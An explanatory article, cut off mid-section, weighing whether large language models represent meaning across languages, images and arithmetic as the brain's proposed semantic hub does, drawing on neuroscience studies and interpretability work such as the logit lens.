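# Do large language models handle different kinds of data as the human brain does?

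## What is being compared, and how strong is the claim?

A person can recognise a dog from a photograph, a bark, the word "dog" or, if they know some Chinese, the word 狗 (gǒu). Neuroscientists commonly explain this by concepts, pieces of knowledge that do not depend on the sense through which a person reached them. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now also handle pictures, sound, many languages, computer code and arithmetic. Since 2024, researchers have asked whether the models handle this variety as the brain does, and some have reported similarities.

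A data type is a form in which content reaches a system, such as English text, Chinese text, code or images. A modality is a data type that belongs to one channel of input, such as vision, hearing or written language. A photograph of a dog and the sound of a bark therefore differ in modality, while the written words "dog" and 狗 differ only in language.

### One dog in four forms

The four inputs have almost nothing in common when they reach the body. The photograph is a pattern of light, the bark is a pressure wave, and the two written words have no strokes in common. They also relate to the animal in different ways. Sirri, Guerra and colleagues (2020), in *Infants' conceptual representations of meaningful verbal and nonverbal sounds*, point out that a dog causes its bark, whereas only convention ties the word to the dog. To treat all four as the same thing, the brain has to get from each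 of them to the knowledge that this is an animal, that it has four legs, and that it may bite. This requires a representation of dogs, an internal state that carries information about them and that later processing can use, and the brain must be able to reach it from each kind of input.

Some kinds of input may call up a concept more readily than others. Sirri and colleagues played thirty adults either a word or a typical sound for one of six things, such as a cow or a telephone, and then had them press a button to show whether a picture matched. Accuracy was between 94 and 97 per cent with both cues. Responses took 572 milliseconds on average after a word and 589 after a sound. The difference is small, and the overall effect of cue type fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051), though a direct comparison of the averages was significant. Infants up to eighteen months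 old showed no such advantage for words, so it may develop later, with language.

Van de Putte, De Baene and colleagues (2018), in *Neural overlap of L1 and L2 semantic representations*, scanned the brains of Dutch-French bilinguals and could identify a concept in one language (*maan*, "moon") from brain activity for the same concept in the other (*lune*). The regions that allowed this differed between naming pictures, reading and listening, so the result alone is not enough to point to a single shared region. Such a region should respond to a word's meaning whether a person hears or reads the word. *Fractionating the anterior temporal lobe*, a brain-imaging study, applies this standard.

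A language model converts every input into lists of numbers and computes with those. To treat the four dogs as the same thing, it would have to turn four very different sets of lists into similar ones somewhere between input and output. It might instead keep a separate compartment for each data type, with the dog in Chinese in one and the photographed dog in another. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out which of these happens.

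### From input to next token

A model takes in its input as tokens. In text, a token ranges from a single character to a whole word. Google's *Understand and count tokens*, part of the documentation for its Gemini models, puts a token at about four characters. Gemini also turns pictures and sound into tokens, counting a small image, up to 384 pixels on each side, as 258 tokens and audio as 32 tokens a second. A short word like "dog" can therefore be one token, while a two-second recording of a bark is 64 and a small photo of a dog is 258.

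*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way of feeding pictures into a model. The software cuts the image into patches, converts each patch into a list of numbers, and feeds these "image tokens" into the model together with the text tokens. In many models an image token has no entry in the vocabulary, so the model can take it in but cannot produce it as output as it can a word.

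Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a widely used textbook, describes a transformer as a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each token starts as a list of numbers. Each layer computes something from the lists it receives, adds the result to them and passes them on. The list that represents one piece of input at one layer is called a hidden state. It has the same length at every layer (512 numbers in the original transformer, several thousand in most large models today) and for every data type. Because the lengths match, a researcher can directly compare the hidden state for a patch of fur in an image with the one for the word "dog".

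Tokens also have to affect one another. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", "it" is the chicken, but if "tired" is changed to "wide", "it" is the road. Attention heads are the parts of a layer that move information between tokens. A head computes three shorter lists from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. It then scores every token so far against the current one as (query · key) / √d, where the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and d is the length of the lists. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the values. One more multiplication restores this sum to the full length, and the result is added to the current token's hidden state. A layer has several heads working in parallel, eight in the original transformer, and different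 heads may pick up different relations. Most language models work from left to right, so at the word "it" they have not yet reached the deciding adjective, and the hidden state there may well carry traces of both chicken and road.

After the last layer, the model scores the final hidden state against every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. Training consists mostly of adjusting the model's internal numbers, at each position in an enormous quantity of text, so that the token that actually came next becomes more probable. This training doesn't directly reward the model for placing "dog" near 狗. Wu and colleagues make the same point about the image models they examined, which were not explicitly trained to match pictures to captions. If hidden states for related inputs do end up close to each other, it is because that helps with prediction.

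How near is near? The usual measure is cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists and ignores their lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Suppose that hidden states had only two numbers, with "dog" at (3, 4), 狗 at (4, 3) and "telephone" at (4, −3). Each has length 5, by Pythagoras, so the bottom of the fraction is 5×5 = 25 for any pair. For "dog" and 狗, the top is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24, which gives a similarity of 0.96. For "dog" and "telephone", the top is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0. A hidden state at (6, 8) would have a similarity of 1 with "dog" because it points the same way, and one at (−3, −4) would have a similarity of −1 because it points the opposite way.

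A similarity score such as 0.6 is hard to interpret on its own when each representation consists of thousands of numbers. Wu and colleagues therefore test whether an English sentence is closer to its Chinese translation than to an unrelated Chinese sentence. A model has a shared space if inputs with similar meanings are close together in this relative sense, whatever their data type.

### Concepts, abstraction and generalisation

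Closeness is only part of what people mean by a concept. Shani (2026), in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, notes that researchers commonly define concepts as abstract, compact representations of knowledge, but that psychology and AI have no agreed mathematics for them. She proposes asking what concepts allow a system to do, and lists thirteen operations, without claiming that the list is complete. Her running example is the zebra, but the four operations described here use dogs. Abstraction finds what many particular dogs share and drops incidental details, such as one dog's collar. Generalisation extends an existing concept to a new case, such as an unfamiliar breed. Inference gets from "it is a dog" to "it has lungs" without checking directly. Grounding connects the concept to something outside the system of concepts, such as the look and smell of actual dogs.

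Similarity is one of the thirteen operations, and the easiest to express with lists of numbers. Shani argues that inference and grounding need machinery beyond the geometry, and that composition, the building of complex concepts from simple ones, mostly does too. A high cosine similarity between "dog" and 狗 is therefore direct evidence about similarity but not about most of the other operations.

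The word "generalisation" also causes confusion, because the fields use it differently. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) identifies three senses: the process of forming a rule or concept from examples, the resulting rule or concept, and its application to new data. Cognitive scientists typically call the process abstraction. Researchers in statistical machine learning emphasise the application, meaning accurate predictions on new data. An engineer who reports that a model generalises may mean only that it makes such predictions, while a psychologist may read the report as a claim about how the model formed its concepts.

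### What MIT announced and what the paper claims

The comparison reached general readers through an MIT press announcement of 19 February 2025, *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* (2025). The full headline ends "in a general way", by which MIT meant that one central mechanism serves many data types. MIT makes a weaker claim further down, that the researchers found evidence that models "share some similarities with the human brain". It then describes neuroscientists' belief that the brain has a "semantic hub" in the anterior temporal lobe, which combines information from "spokes", the regions for single senses. MIT follows this with the stronger claim that models "use a similar mechanism", in which the first layers act as the spokes and the internal layers as the hub.

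Wu and colleagues propose the semantic hub hypothesis, which holds that language models have a shared space comparable to the brain's semantic hub. Their paper's title mentions neither brains nor reasoning. They write that English makes this space readable "to an extent". They also describe the brain's hub as something researchers have "hypothesized to exist", so the comparison is between two hypothesized structures.

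All the paper's experiments are on models. It reports that inputs with similar meanings produce similar hidden states, and that altering those states changes the output in predictable ways, but it does not collect brain recordings or compare the models with existing ones. Its only links to the brain are a borrowed name and an argument by analogy that, since brains and models both have limited resources, it is "perhaps unsurprising" that both make use of a hub. This argument treats the brain's hub as real, though the sentence before it in the paper presents that hub as hypothetical.

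Some of the boldness comes from the paper as well as the press office. Wu and colleagues write that a model "thinks" in English (the quotation marks are theirs, and MIT kept them), and they interpret one of their arithmetic results as a change in the model's reasoning process. The headline's "reason" therefore has some basis in the paper. Combining it with "like human brains" has much less, because the theory that Wu and colleagues borrowed from neuroscience is about how the brain organises knowledge of meanings, not how people reason. In MIT's announcement, Mor Geva Pipek, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University who took no part in the work, praised the "interesting connection to neuroscience" and spoke of links to brain function as something for future research to study.

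Using the same term for models and brains can also make the likeness look settled before anyone has tested it. Wu and colleagues call the model's shared space its "semantic hub", which is also the name for a brain region. It is safer to keep "semantic hub" for the brain region and "shared space" for models.

### Three claims of rising strength

"Like human brains" can mean at least three things, and evidence for a weaker one is not yet evidence for a stronger.

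The most modest claim is that models and brains organise content alike. In both, a photograph of a dog and the written word "dog" would produce similar internal states, with the states for wolves close to them and those for telephones far away. The results of Wu and colleagues concern this organisation in models, and those of Van de Putte and colleagues concern it in brains. Showing that the two are alike requires comparing their patterns with each other.

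A stronger claim is that models and people reason in similar steps, passing through corresponding intermediate states. For example, a person and a model may both conclude that Rex is asleep after being told that every dog in the house is asleep and that Rex is a dog in the house. A shared organisation does not establish that they reached this conclusion in similar steps, just as two drivers with the same map can plan their routes by different methods.

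Success at the same task does not establish that a model works as the brain does, either. An article from MIT's McGovern Institute (2023) describes an example from navigation. Brains track a moving animal's position with the help of specialised neurons called grid cells. Some researchers had found components very like grid cells in artificial networks that did the same job, and had argued that brains must have grid cells because of that job. Ila Fiete's team then found many networks that solved the problem without such components. Fiete suggests that setting a problem so complex that it has only one solution might produce brain-like models. The argument from limited resources seems to depend on a similar condition. Limited resources favour sharing knowledge across data types in both brains and models, but they would lead to a common design only if there are few economical ways to share it,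 and nobody has shown that.

Evelina Fedorenko, a neuroscientist at MIT, told the McGovern Institute that until recently she had expected neural networks that could reason to be a long way off, but that large reasoning models then seemed to do much better. She was surprised by what the models can do, and it would take separate evidence to show that they do it the way people do. Such evidence could include going through similar intermediate steps, or slowing down and making mistakes in the same places.

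The strongest claim is that a model understands what a dog is as people do. On some accounts, such understanding requires grounding, a connection to actual dogs. Even a perfect match with the brain in organisation and steps would then not be enough, because a system with no connection to any dog could still have all the right distances between its hidden states. Other accounts require only the right abilities. On those, a model might understand by means very unlike the brain's, so failing to find the likeness would be only weak evidence against its understanding. The likeness may not matter much for practical purposes either. Ilievski and colleagues hold that people and AI systems can work together well if the results of their generalisation agree, whatever process produced them.

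## How does the human brain form concepts that hold across the senses?

In the nineteenth century, the neurologists Carl Wernicke and Theodor Meynert proposed that the brain stores its knowledge of an apple in separate places, with the look in visual areas, the taste in another area and the name in a third. Connections run between all of these areas, and no central area combines them. Tasting an apple activates the record of its taste, which activates the others, and the concept "apple" is all of them active together. In *Neurocognitive insights on conceptual knowledge and its breakdown* (2014), the neuroscientist Matthew Lambon Ralph points out that Wernicke and Meynert accepted a consequence of this theory, which is that only very widespread brain damage can destroy a concept. Lambon Ralph, who has done much to develop the main alternative, considers this false because damage to particular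 regions can destroy a concept.

### A pear, an orange and a light bulb

A pear is shaped more like a light bulb than like an orange. *Controlled Semantic Cognition* (Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga, 2026) uses these three objects to show how misleading a single sense can be. A person who went by shape alone would group the pear with the bulb. Touch, taste and smell correct the mistake, but only if some part of the brain combines information from all the senses. Direct connections between information from different senses let the sight of a pear call up its taste, but they can do this for each object separately, without any part of the brain representing that pears and oranges belong together.

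The hub-and-spoke theory adds a semantic hub that connects the brain's regions for single senses, movement and words, which it calls spokes. Karalyn Patterson, Peter Nestor and Timothy Rogers set out the theory in a 2007 review, and Lambon Ralph and colleagues extended it in 2017. The theory places the hub in the anterior temporal lobes, the front ends of the lobes that run along the sides of the brain. When someone sees a pear, the visual spoke works out its shape and colour and passes them to the hub. The hub settles into a pattern of activity characteristic of pears, and this pattern activates the other spokes, which supply the taste, the feel and the word "pear". If the person hears the word instead, the process starts in the verbal spoke and produces much the same pattern in the hub.

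The hub's patterns for pears and oranges are similar, and its pattern for light bulbs is quite different. This is because a pattern has to lead to the right taste and smell as well as the right outline, so one that reflected only the outline would be of little use. According to the theory, the brain acquires such patterns as a by-product of learning to get from any spoke to any other.

On this theory, both the hub and the spokes contribute to a concept, which would explain why damage to brain regions for action affects knowledge of tools more than knowledge of other things. The left and right anterior temporal lobes also differ somewhat. Written words engage the left more, and social concepts often engage the right more, but Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga treat the two lobes as parts of one system.

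### What semantic dementia takes away

The case for a hub began largely with semantic dementia, a disease in which both anterior temporal lobes waste away and patients lose their knowledge of the world. A patient may be unable to name an orange and may also not know to peel it before eating. *Concepts, Control, and Context* (Hoffman, McClelland and Lambon Ralph, 2018) lists failures in naming pictures, understanding words, using objects and recognising things by taste or smell. Other abilities last much longer. Three patients described by the neuropsychologist Elizabeth Warrington in 1975 could still perceive well and remember everyday events.

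People with semantic dementia fail to understand what a dog is by any route, including speech, writing and pictures, which suggests that they have lost the concept itself. People with word deafness also fail to understand the spoken word "dog", but they know what a dog is as soon as they read the word or see a picture, because they have lost only one route to the concept.

Neurologists had little chance to notice this in stroke patients. Because of how blood reaches the brain, a stroke is unlikely to damage both anterior temporal lobes, and damage to only one has much milder effects. Functional brain imaging also often missed the region because the signal there is poor.

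The link between the site of brain damage and the loss of concepts is less clear than this suggests. Snowden, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *Naming and conceptual understanding in frontotemporal dementia*, compared test scores with brain scans in 32 people with semantic dementia and 71 with a related dementia that mainly affects behaviour. In the semantic dementia group, scores for matching a printed word to one of four pictures were more closely related to shrinkage at the back of the temporal lobes than at the front. Answers of "don't know", which suggest a lost concept, were also associated with damage further back. Damage at the very front was associated with answers such as "when it rains" for an umbrella, which showed that the person still knew something about umbrellas.

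Snowden and colleagues conclude that the anterior temporal lobes are not a semantic hub. But nearly all people with semantic dementia have severe damage at the front of the temporal lobes, so there may be too little variation there to detect a correlation. This can't fully explain the result, because in an earlier group of such patients, the same team found that naming scores did correlate with damage at the front, while comprehension again correlated with damage at the back.

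Dementia also spreads, so no patient has damage in one place only. Magnetic stimulation avoids this problem by using a coil held against the scalp to briefly disturb the cortex beneath it in people with healthy brains. In *Induction of Semantic Impairments Using rTMS*, Pobric, Jefferies and Lambon Ralph (2010) present the impairments caused by repeated pulses as evidence for the hub-and-spoke theory. In other studies, they describe the effect as mimicking semantic dementia and argue that concepts depend on both anterior temporal lobes. Such experiments are good evidence that the region contributes to understanding during the test, but weaker evidence that it stores the concepts, since interfering with retrieval could cause much the same impairments.

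### Seven networks with three artificial senses

If semantic dementia destroys a hub, destroying the hub of a simulated brain should produce similar symptoms. Rogers and colleagues tested this in 2004 with an artificial neural network. Its outer units stood for the names, verbal descriptions and visual properties of 48 objects. The hub, another set of units, received no outside input and passed activity between the outer units. The network learned, through many small adjustments to its connections, to produce a dog's appearance and description when given the name "dog". The hub developed a pattern of activity for each object, and similar objects had similar patterns. As the team removed more and more of the hub's connections, the network lost both verbal and visual knowledge, much as patients do. Hoffman and colleagues later started from this network when building their own.

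This made the theory workable, but a different design might have done just as well. In *Reverse-Engineering the Cortical Architecture for Controlled Semantic Cognition*, Jackson, Rogers and Lambon Ralph (2021) therefore built and compared seven networks with different designs. All had 60 hidden units (units between input and output) and 3,132 adjustable connections, so none had an advantage in size.

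The networks learned about sixteen invented items, each with twelve features in each of three artificial senses. To reproduce the pear problem, the team made five features within each sense form a separate grouping, as shape groups the pear with the bulb. Twelve other features, spread over all three senses, formed a common grouping. The local grouping was therefore stronger within any one sense, with five features against an average of four, but the common grouping was stronger across all three senses, with twelve features against five for each local grouping.

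In the main experiment, each of seven networks received an item's features in one sense and had to produce its features in the same sense or another. Three possible inputs and three possible outputs made nine tasks, including one like repeating a word and another like naming a picture. Each task revealed only part of an item. Training continued until every output was within 0.2 of its target, so all seven networks met the same standard.

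The team then measured how similar each network's internal patterns were for every pair of items, and correlated these similarities with the items' actual similarity across all 36 features. A perfect match would score 1. The last column below gives each design's approximate advantage over the simplest, calculated from the midpoints of the confidence intervals Jackson and colleagues report for the differences.

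| Design | Hidden layers | Hubs joining pairs of senses | One hub for all senses | Shortcuts | Advantage in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct connections only | 1 | no | no | no | 0 |
| Pair hubs | 1 | yes | no | no | 0.07 |
| Shallow single hub | 1 | no | yes | no | 0.29 |
| Deep single hub | 2 | no | yes | no | 0.43 |
| Deep single hub with shortcuts | 2 | no | yes | yes | 0.57 |
| Deep hub and pair hubs | 2 | yes | yes | no | 0.06 |
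| Deep hub and pair hubs with shortcuts | 2 | yes | yes | yes | 0.36 |

A network that joined the senses in pairs and then joined the results in a central hub had every kind of meeting point, but without shortcuts it surprisingly did no better than a network with pair hubs and no central hub. The pair hubs let it give the right answer every time without using the central hub. It could get from sight to action through the hub for those two, and from words to sight through another. Training changes only what improves the answers, so there was little pressure to use the central hub. A network learns the structure common to all the senses only if information from all of them has to pass through the same units and connections somewhere.

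Shortcuts are direct connections between the sensory units and the deep hub that skip the layer in between. The winning network had only one in 24 of the possible shortcuts. Deep networks learn slowly at first because training corrections can fade, or grow far too large, as they pass back through the layers. Shortcuts give the corrections a shorter path. Jackson and colleagues suggest that shortcuts may also "warm up" the hub with a rough version of the item before the slower route delivers the rest.

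The network with only direct connections, however, learned fastest. Adding a second layer made learning much slower, though shortcuts recovered some of the lost speed. The winning design is therefore the best one for finding structure across the senses, which is what the team chose to measure, using items whose structure no single sense would reveal. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the hub-and-spoke theory for years. Even so, the comparison was fair in that every network had the same resources and was trained on the same material. The networks did equally well at the tasks but differed greatly inside, as did the navigation networks that Ila Fiete's team studied.

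### Keeping the concept apart from the task

Grouping the pear with the light bulb is correct when the task is to sort objects by shape, but the person sorting them should still know afterwards that a pear is a fruit. The brain therefore has to keep concepts stable while using only the parts that the task requires. Neuroscientists call this selection semantic control, and attribute it mainly to regions in the left frontal lobe and towards the back of the temporal lobe.

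In the simulations, three extra units signalled which senses mattered for the task. The score was about 0.3 lower when the team connected these units to the hub than when they connected them to the spokes. Connecting them to the hub made its pattern for an item vary with the task, so it was hard to combine what the network had learned about the item on different occasions. The second layer helped because it kept the task signals further from the hub. In a first experiment without these signals, depth had made no detectable difference.

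Patients' mistakes fit this division. When asked to name pictures, people whose control regions were damaged by a stroke may say "acorn" for a squirrel or "has stripes" for a zebra. They still have the knowledge but retrieve the wrong part of it. People with semantic dementia more often say "horse" for the zebra or "animal" for the squirrel. They answer with a name, as asked, but have lost the detail needed to choose the correct one. The winning network made both kinds of mistake. Noise in its control signals caused it to produce features that the task didn't call for, while cutting connections to the hub led to wrong features of the type requested.

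The simulations also imply that the brain's control regions should connect mainly to areas behind the hub, but Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the anatomical evidence doesn't settle whether they do.

### Signals inside the temporal pole

Electrodes inside the brain can track activity millisecond by millisecond. In *Uncovering the fast, directional signal flow through the human temporal pole*, Tiesinga, Platonov and colleagues (2023) studied epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the temporal pole, the foremost part of the temporal lobe. The patients watched short videos of a man or a woman handling an object, judging the actor's sex in one task and identifying the action in the other. The researchers regard "male" and "female" as concepts that a hub would hold, whereas telling two simple hand actions apart relies on other systems.

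In nineteen patients, sites in the right temporal pole responded when the patient judged the actor's sex. At the tip of the pole, 85 per cent of recording sites responded, compared with 57 per cent in the ventrolateral area (the underside and outer side just behind the tip) and 8 per cent in the upper part. The responses began about 180 milliseconds after the first image appeared and lasted roughly 100 milliseconds.

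The team used Granger causality to find the direction of the signals. If past activity at site A helps predict activity at site B, even after accounting for B's own past, that is evidence of a signal from A to B. It is not proof, because a third site might be driving both. In all four patients with suitable recordings, signals travelled from the ventrolateral area to the tip first and then back, and the return signals were stronger. Frontal activity influenced the forward signal more than the return signal, which seems at least compatible with control acting on the way into the hub.

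Tiesinga and colleagues propose that the ventrolateral area gathers the visual evidence, the tip produces a label for the category, and the label then activates the category's features back in the ventrolateral area. The label is an internal marker, not a word, that links the features of, say, a woman. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga match this sequence to the winning network, with the ventrolateral area as the intermediate layer and the tip as the deep hub, and describe the agreement as remarkable. However, they were comparing their own earlier studies, and the patients in this experiment only saw videos and never heard a woman's voice or read the word "woman". The claim that the tip brings the senses together is therefore an inference from its connections and its place in the sequence.

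Some single neurons respond to the same thing in very different forms. In 2005, Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues, who also worked with epilepsy patients, reported a cell that fired at photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Researchers now call such neurons concept cells. They lie in the medial temporal lobe, which includes the hippocampus and is essential for forming new memories, so they are not direct evidence for a hub at the front of the temporal lobe.

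### What a scanner can read, whatever the format

Electrodes record only from the places where surgeons put them. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of brain activity, is slower but covers the whole brain. In *Modality-agnostic decoding of vision and language from fMRI*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) scanned six people as each viewed more than 8,000 items over ten or eleven sessions. The items were photographs of everyday scenes and one-sentence descriptions of such scenes. The participants pressed a button whenever an item matched the one before, including when a caption correctly described the preceding picture.

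The team trained decoders, programs that estimate from brain activity what a person is looking at. A decoder predicts the list of numbers that an AI model produces for the picture or caption, and the researchers check which item's list is closest. Some decoders were trained on brain activity for pictures only, some for captions only, and some for both, without labels to distinguish the two. The decoders trained on both did as well on pictures as the picture-only decoders. They did better on captions than the caption-only decoders, because the training on pictures helped. They also did better than the other decoders when participants imagined a scene, although none of the training data came from imagination.

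A single decoder could benefit in this way only if the brain's responses to pictures and captions have something in common. To find where the brain carries this shared information, the team trained decoders on one small patch of cortex at a time. They found it across a large network, mostly in the left hemisphere, that included nearly every region earlier studies had proposed.

This is compatible with the hub theory as its supporters now present it, though not with the simplest version, in which concepts are in one place and raw sensation is everywhere else. In the winning simulation, signals flowed back from the hub, so regions that received input from only one sense also came to carry information about the others. Decoding information from a region also doesn't show that the brain would lose that information without the region, and Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga note that damage outside the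 anterior temporal lobes does not usually erase concepts. The study compared pictures with language, but participants took in both by sight, so it doesn't show whether hearing a dog bark would have produced the same pattern as seeing a picture of a dog or reading about one.

Attention makes a large difference to how accurately a decoder can identify pictures and captions from brain activity. In a follow-up, *Attention increases the spread of modality-invariant information across the cortex*, Nikolaus, Mozafari and colleagues (2026) brought back five of the six participants and told them to attend only to the pictures or only to the captions. The researchers measured how often the decoder's guess was closer to the right item than to a wrong one, which would happen half the time by chance. Accuracy was about 14 percentage points lower for ignored captions and about 5 points lower for ignored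 pictures. When a decoder trained on one format had to identify items in the other, accuracy was about 8 points lower for ignored items.

Even without attention, a little of the information common to pictures and sentences remained, mostly in a small area on the left where the parietal and temporal lobes meet. With attention, it spread over much of the cortex. Recognising what a picture and a sentence have in common therefore seems partly automatic, though most of the brain is involved only when a person pays attention. The small area is well away from the anterior temporal lobes, which could be evidence against a hub in those lobes, but the standard type of scan used loses signal there.

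### How many hubs, and where?

The simulations pose a problem for theories that, following Wernicke and Meynert, still explain concepts by connections between sensory and motor regions alone. The network representing this view learned every task but failed to capture how the items were related. Theories with several convergence zones are harder to rule out. They hold that information from different senses comes together in several places, with some zones feeding into more abstract ones.

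Kuhnke, Kiefer and Hartwigsen (2021), in *Task-Dependent Functional and Effective Connectivity during Conceptual Processing*, defend a version of this view that keeps the hub. They re-examined scans of forty people who had read words and judged whether the things named were closely associated with sounds or with actions. An area in the left parietal lobe, towards the top and back of the brain, responded to both kinds of association. The anterior temporal lobe responded more to real words than to invented ones, but its response did not differ between sounds and actions. The researchers infer that the parietal area combines information from different senses while preserving which sense it came from, and that the anterior temporal lobe holds more abstract information.

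This arrangement resembles the pair-hub design, which performed very poorly in the simulations. The two may not conflict, because the parietal area could have a different function. Lambon Ralph describes a long-running disagreement over whether the regions around it store meanings or help control their use, and accepts that they may do both.

Other theories tie meaning more closely to perception and action. On a strongly grounded view, the word "grasp" gets its meaning from the movements of grasping, and no abstract code could replace them, though this view has to account for what blind people know about colour. Tomasello, Rezaki and colleagues (2026), in *From cortical and white matter structure to meaning*, support such a view with a simulation based on the brain's own wiring rather than a search for the best design. They modelled twelve areas of the left hemisphere with 15,000 artificial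 neurons, and took the connections between areas from an atlas based on brain scans. Connections grew stronger between neurons that were active together. The network learned object words together with visual activity, and action words together with motor activity.

In the network, action words came to engage the motor areas, and object words the primary visual area. Two better-connected areas, the anterior temporal and the lower prefrontal, responded to both kinds of word, although the team had not assigned them that role. A third area, between the temporal and occipital lobes, did the same in some versions of the wiring. On this account, a region becomes a hub because it is well connected, and a brain may have several hubs. However, the network learned only two kinds of word, and the researchers did not test whether it grouped pears with oranges.

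Researchers who accept a single hub in the anterior temporal lobe disagree about its exact position. The recordings by Tiesinga and colleagues point to the tip of the temporal pole. In eight fMRI studies, the strongest responses to meaning were in the ventrolateral area, at least 9 millimetres behind the tip. Jackson, Orban and Tiesinga suspect that this result reflects a limit of the scanner, which blurs together about three seconds of activity, whereas responses in the tip are over in a tenth of a second. Earlier electrode studies had also pointed to the ventrolateral area, but few of their electrodes reached the tip. Recording from both places while people see, hear and read about the same things would help settle the question. If the tip combines information from the senses, it should respond about equally to all three, while responses in the ventrolateral area should differ somewhat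 more.

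## How do language models represent the same meaning in different data types?

Neuroscientists who study the temporal pole depend on the few patients who already have electrodes there. If a language model's developer has released its weights, researchers can read the hidden state for any token at any layer, change it and run the model again. But hidden states are hard to interpret, because each one is a list of several thousand unlabeled numbers.

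### Reading a middle layer as if it were the last

A model normally turns only its last hidden state into probabilities for the next word. In 2020, a writer who goes by the name nostalgebraist proposed doing the same with hidden states from the middle layers, to see which word the model would choose if it stopped early. Researchers call this method the logit lens, after the technical term for a word's score before it becomes a probability:

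p(word | h) = softmax(O · h)

Here h is the hidden state and O is a table with one list of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of h with a token's list is that token's score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total.

In an example with invented numbers, suppose that each hidden state has two numbers and the vocabulary has three words. "Flower" has the list (1, 0), its Chinese translation 花 has (0, 1) and "telephone" has (−1, 0). The model is translating the French word *fleur* into Chinese. If a middle hidden state is (3, 1), the three words score 3, 1 and −3, which gives "flower" 88 per cent and 花 12 per cent. If the last hidden state is (1, 3), they score 1, 3 and −1, which gives 花 87 per cent and "flower" 12 per cent. The logit lens would show an English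 word in the middle of the model, although neither the input nor the output contains any English.

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found this pattern in the Llama-2 models, whose training text is about 90 per cent English. They asked the models to translate a word, repeat it, or fill a gap in a sentence. Their main tests used 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations. In the first half of the layers, neither the correct Chinese word nor its English counterpart had any noticeable probability. The English word's probability rose sharply around the middle, and the Chinese word's overtook it only near the end. This happened in all three sizes of the model, the largest of which has 70 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). When the models repeated a Chinese word, however, its probability rose alongside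 that of the English word.

Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers of Llama-2 work with concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the model saw so much English in training. They reject the idea that the model translates its input into English, works in English and translates the result back, because most of a middle hidden state has no bearing on the next word. They measured how closely hidden states line up with the lists in the vocabulary table, on a scale where a typical word scores 100 per cent. Hidden states in the 70-billion-parameter model scored only about 20 per cent until layer 70 of 80, and about 30 per cent at the end. The rest of a hidden state can carry information that later layers need, such as the context or the language to answer in, which the logit lens cannot reveal.

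### Two tests for a shared space

The semantic hub hypothesis extends this idea from single words to whole sentences and from languages to other data types. Wu and colleagues contrast it with a model that divides its hidden states into a separate region for each data type, and propose two tests.

The first test compares a matching pair with a non-matching pair:

sim(h(x), h(y)) > sim(h(x), h(u))

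Here x is an input of one data type, y is an input of another type with the same meaning, and u is an unrelated input of the same type as y. The function h gives the hidden state at a chosen layer, and sim is cosine similarity. If x is an English sentence, y could be its Chinese translation and u an unrelated Chinese sentence.

The second test applies only if one data type dominated the training, as English usually does:

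p(dominant-language word | h(x)) > p(input-language word | h(x))

The probabilities come from the logit lens, and the two words are translations of each other. In one of the team's examples, x is the Chinese for "This paper is so hard to", and the hypothesis predicts that a middle hidden state will be closer to "write" than to its Chinese equivalent, 写.

A model can pass the first test even if it organises sentences mainly by language rather than meaning. In an invented example, each hidden state has four numbers, of which the first two depend on the language and the last two on the topic. An English sentence about a dog is (2, 0, 1, 0), its Chinese translation is (0, 2, 1, 0), and a Chinese sentence about rain is (0, 2, 0, 1). The English dog sentence has a similarity of 0.2 with its translation and 0 with the Chinese rain sentence, so the model passes. But the English dog sentence has a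 similarity of 0.8 with an English sentence about rain, (2, 0, 0, 1), so sharing a language increases similarity more than sharing a meaning does. Passing the test shows that a model represents meaning in a partly common way across data types, but it doesn't show how different the representations of those types remain.

### Translations, and models with a different main language

For the first test, Wu and colleagues ran 5,260 Chinese news sentences and their professional English translations through four models of seven or eight billion parameters: Llama-2 and Llama-3, trained mainly on English; Baichuan-2, trained mainly on Chinese; and BLOOM, trained on a more balanced mix of languages. English-dominant models tend to switch back to English after a complete Chinese sentence, which would have spoiled the comparison. The team therefore added "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent,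 after each sentence and took the hidden state at the end.

Two unrelated sentences can have similar hidden states because both end in the same phrase, so high raw similarity is weak evidence that they share a meaning. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the average similarity of non-matching pairs at each layer. Translations were still more similar than non-matching pairs in all four models, most clearly in the middle layers.

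The second test used the openings of 1,000 Chinese Wikipedia passages. In Llama-3's early layers, neither the next Chinese word nor its English translation was more probable than chance. From layer 17 to layer 31 of 32, the English word was more probable than the Chinese one, which became more probable only at the very end. The researchers then used the logit lens on 10,000 English and Chinese sentences to estimate which language each layer was closest to overall. Baichuan-2's middle layers were closer to Chinese even when the text was English, the reverse of the Llama pattern. The apparent role of English therefore depends on a model's training data.

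BLOOM had no clear dominant language in its middle layers, where the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no obvious meaning. It still passed the first test, so a model can evidently have a shared space that the logit lens cannot translate into words. Failing the second test is therefore not evidence against a shared space.

### Sums, programs and who sold the cake

Wu and colleagues next compared sums and products in digits with the same expressions in English words. "5+3" and "five plus three" have similar hidden states, as expected, because the model already represents "5" and "five" similarly at the input. Comparing "5+3" with "two plus six" is more informative, because they have the same value but different numbers. Across 13,293 such pairs, hidden states were more similar on average than across about 1.2 million pairs with different values. This could partly reflect the size of the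 numbers. The second number in each expression was a single digit, so two sums with the same value must start with numbers at most eight apart, while sums with different values can start much further apart.

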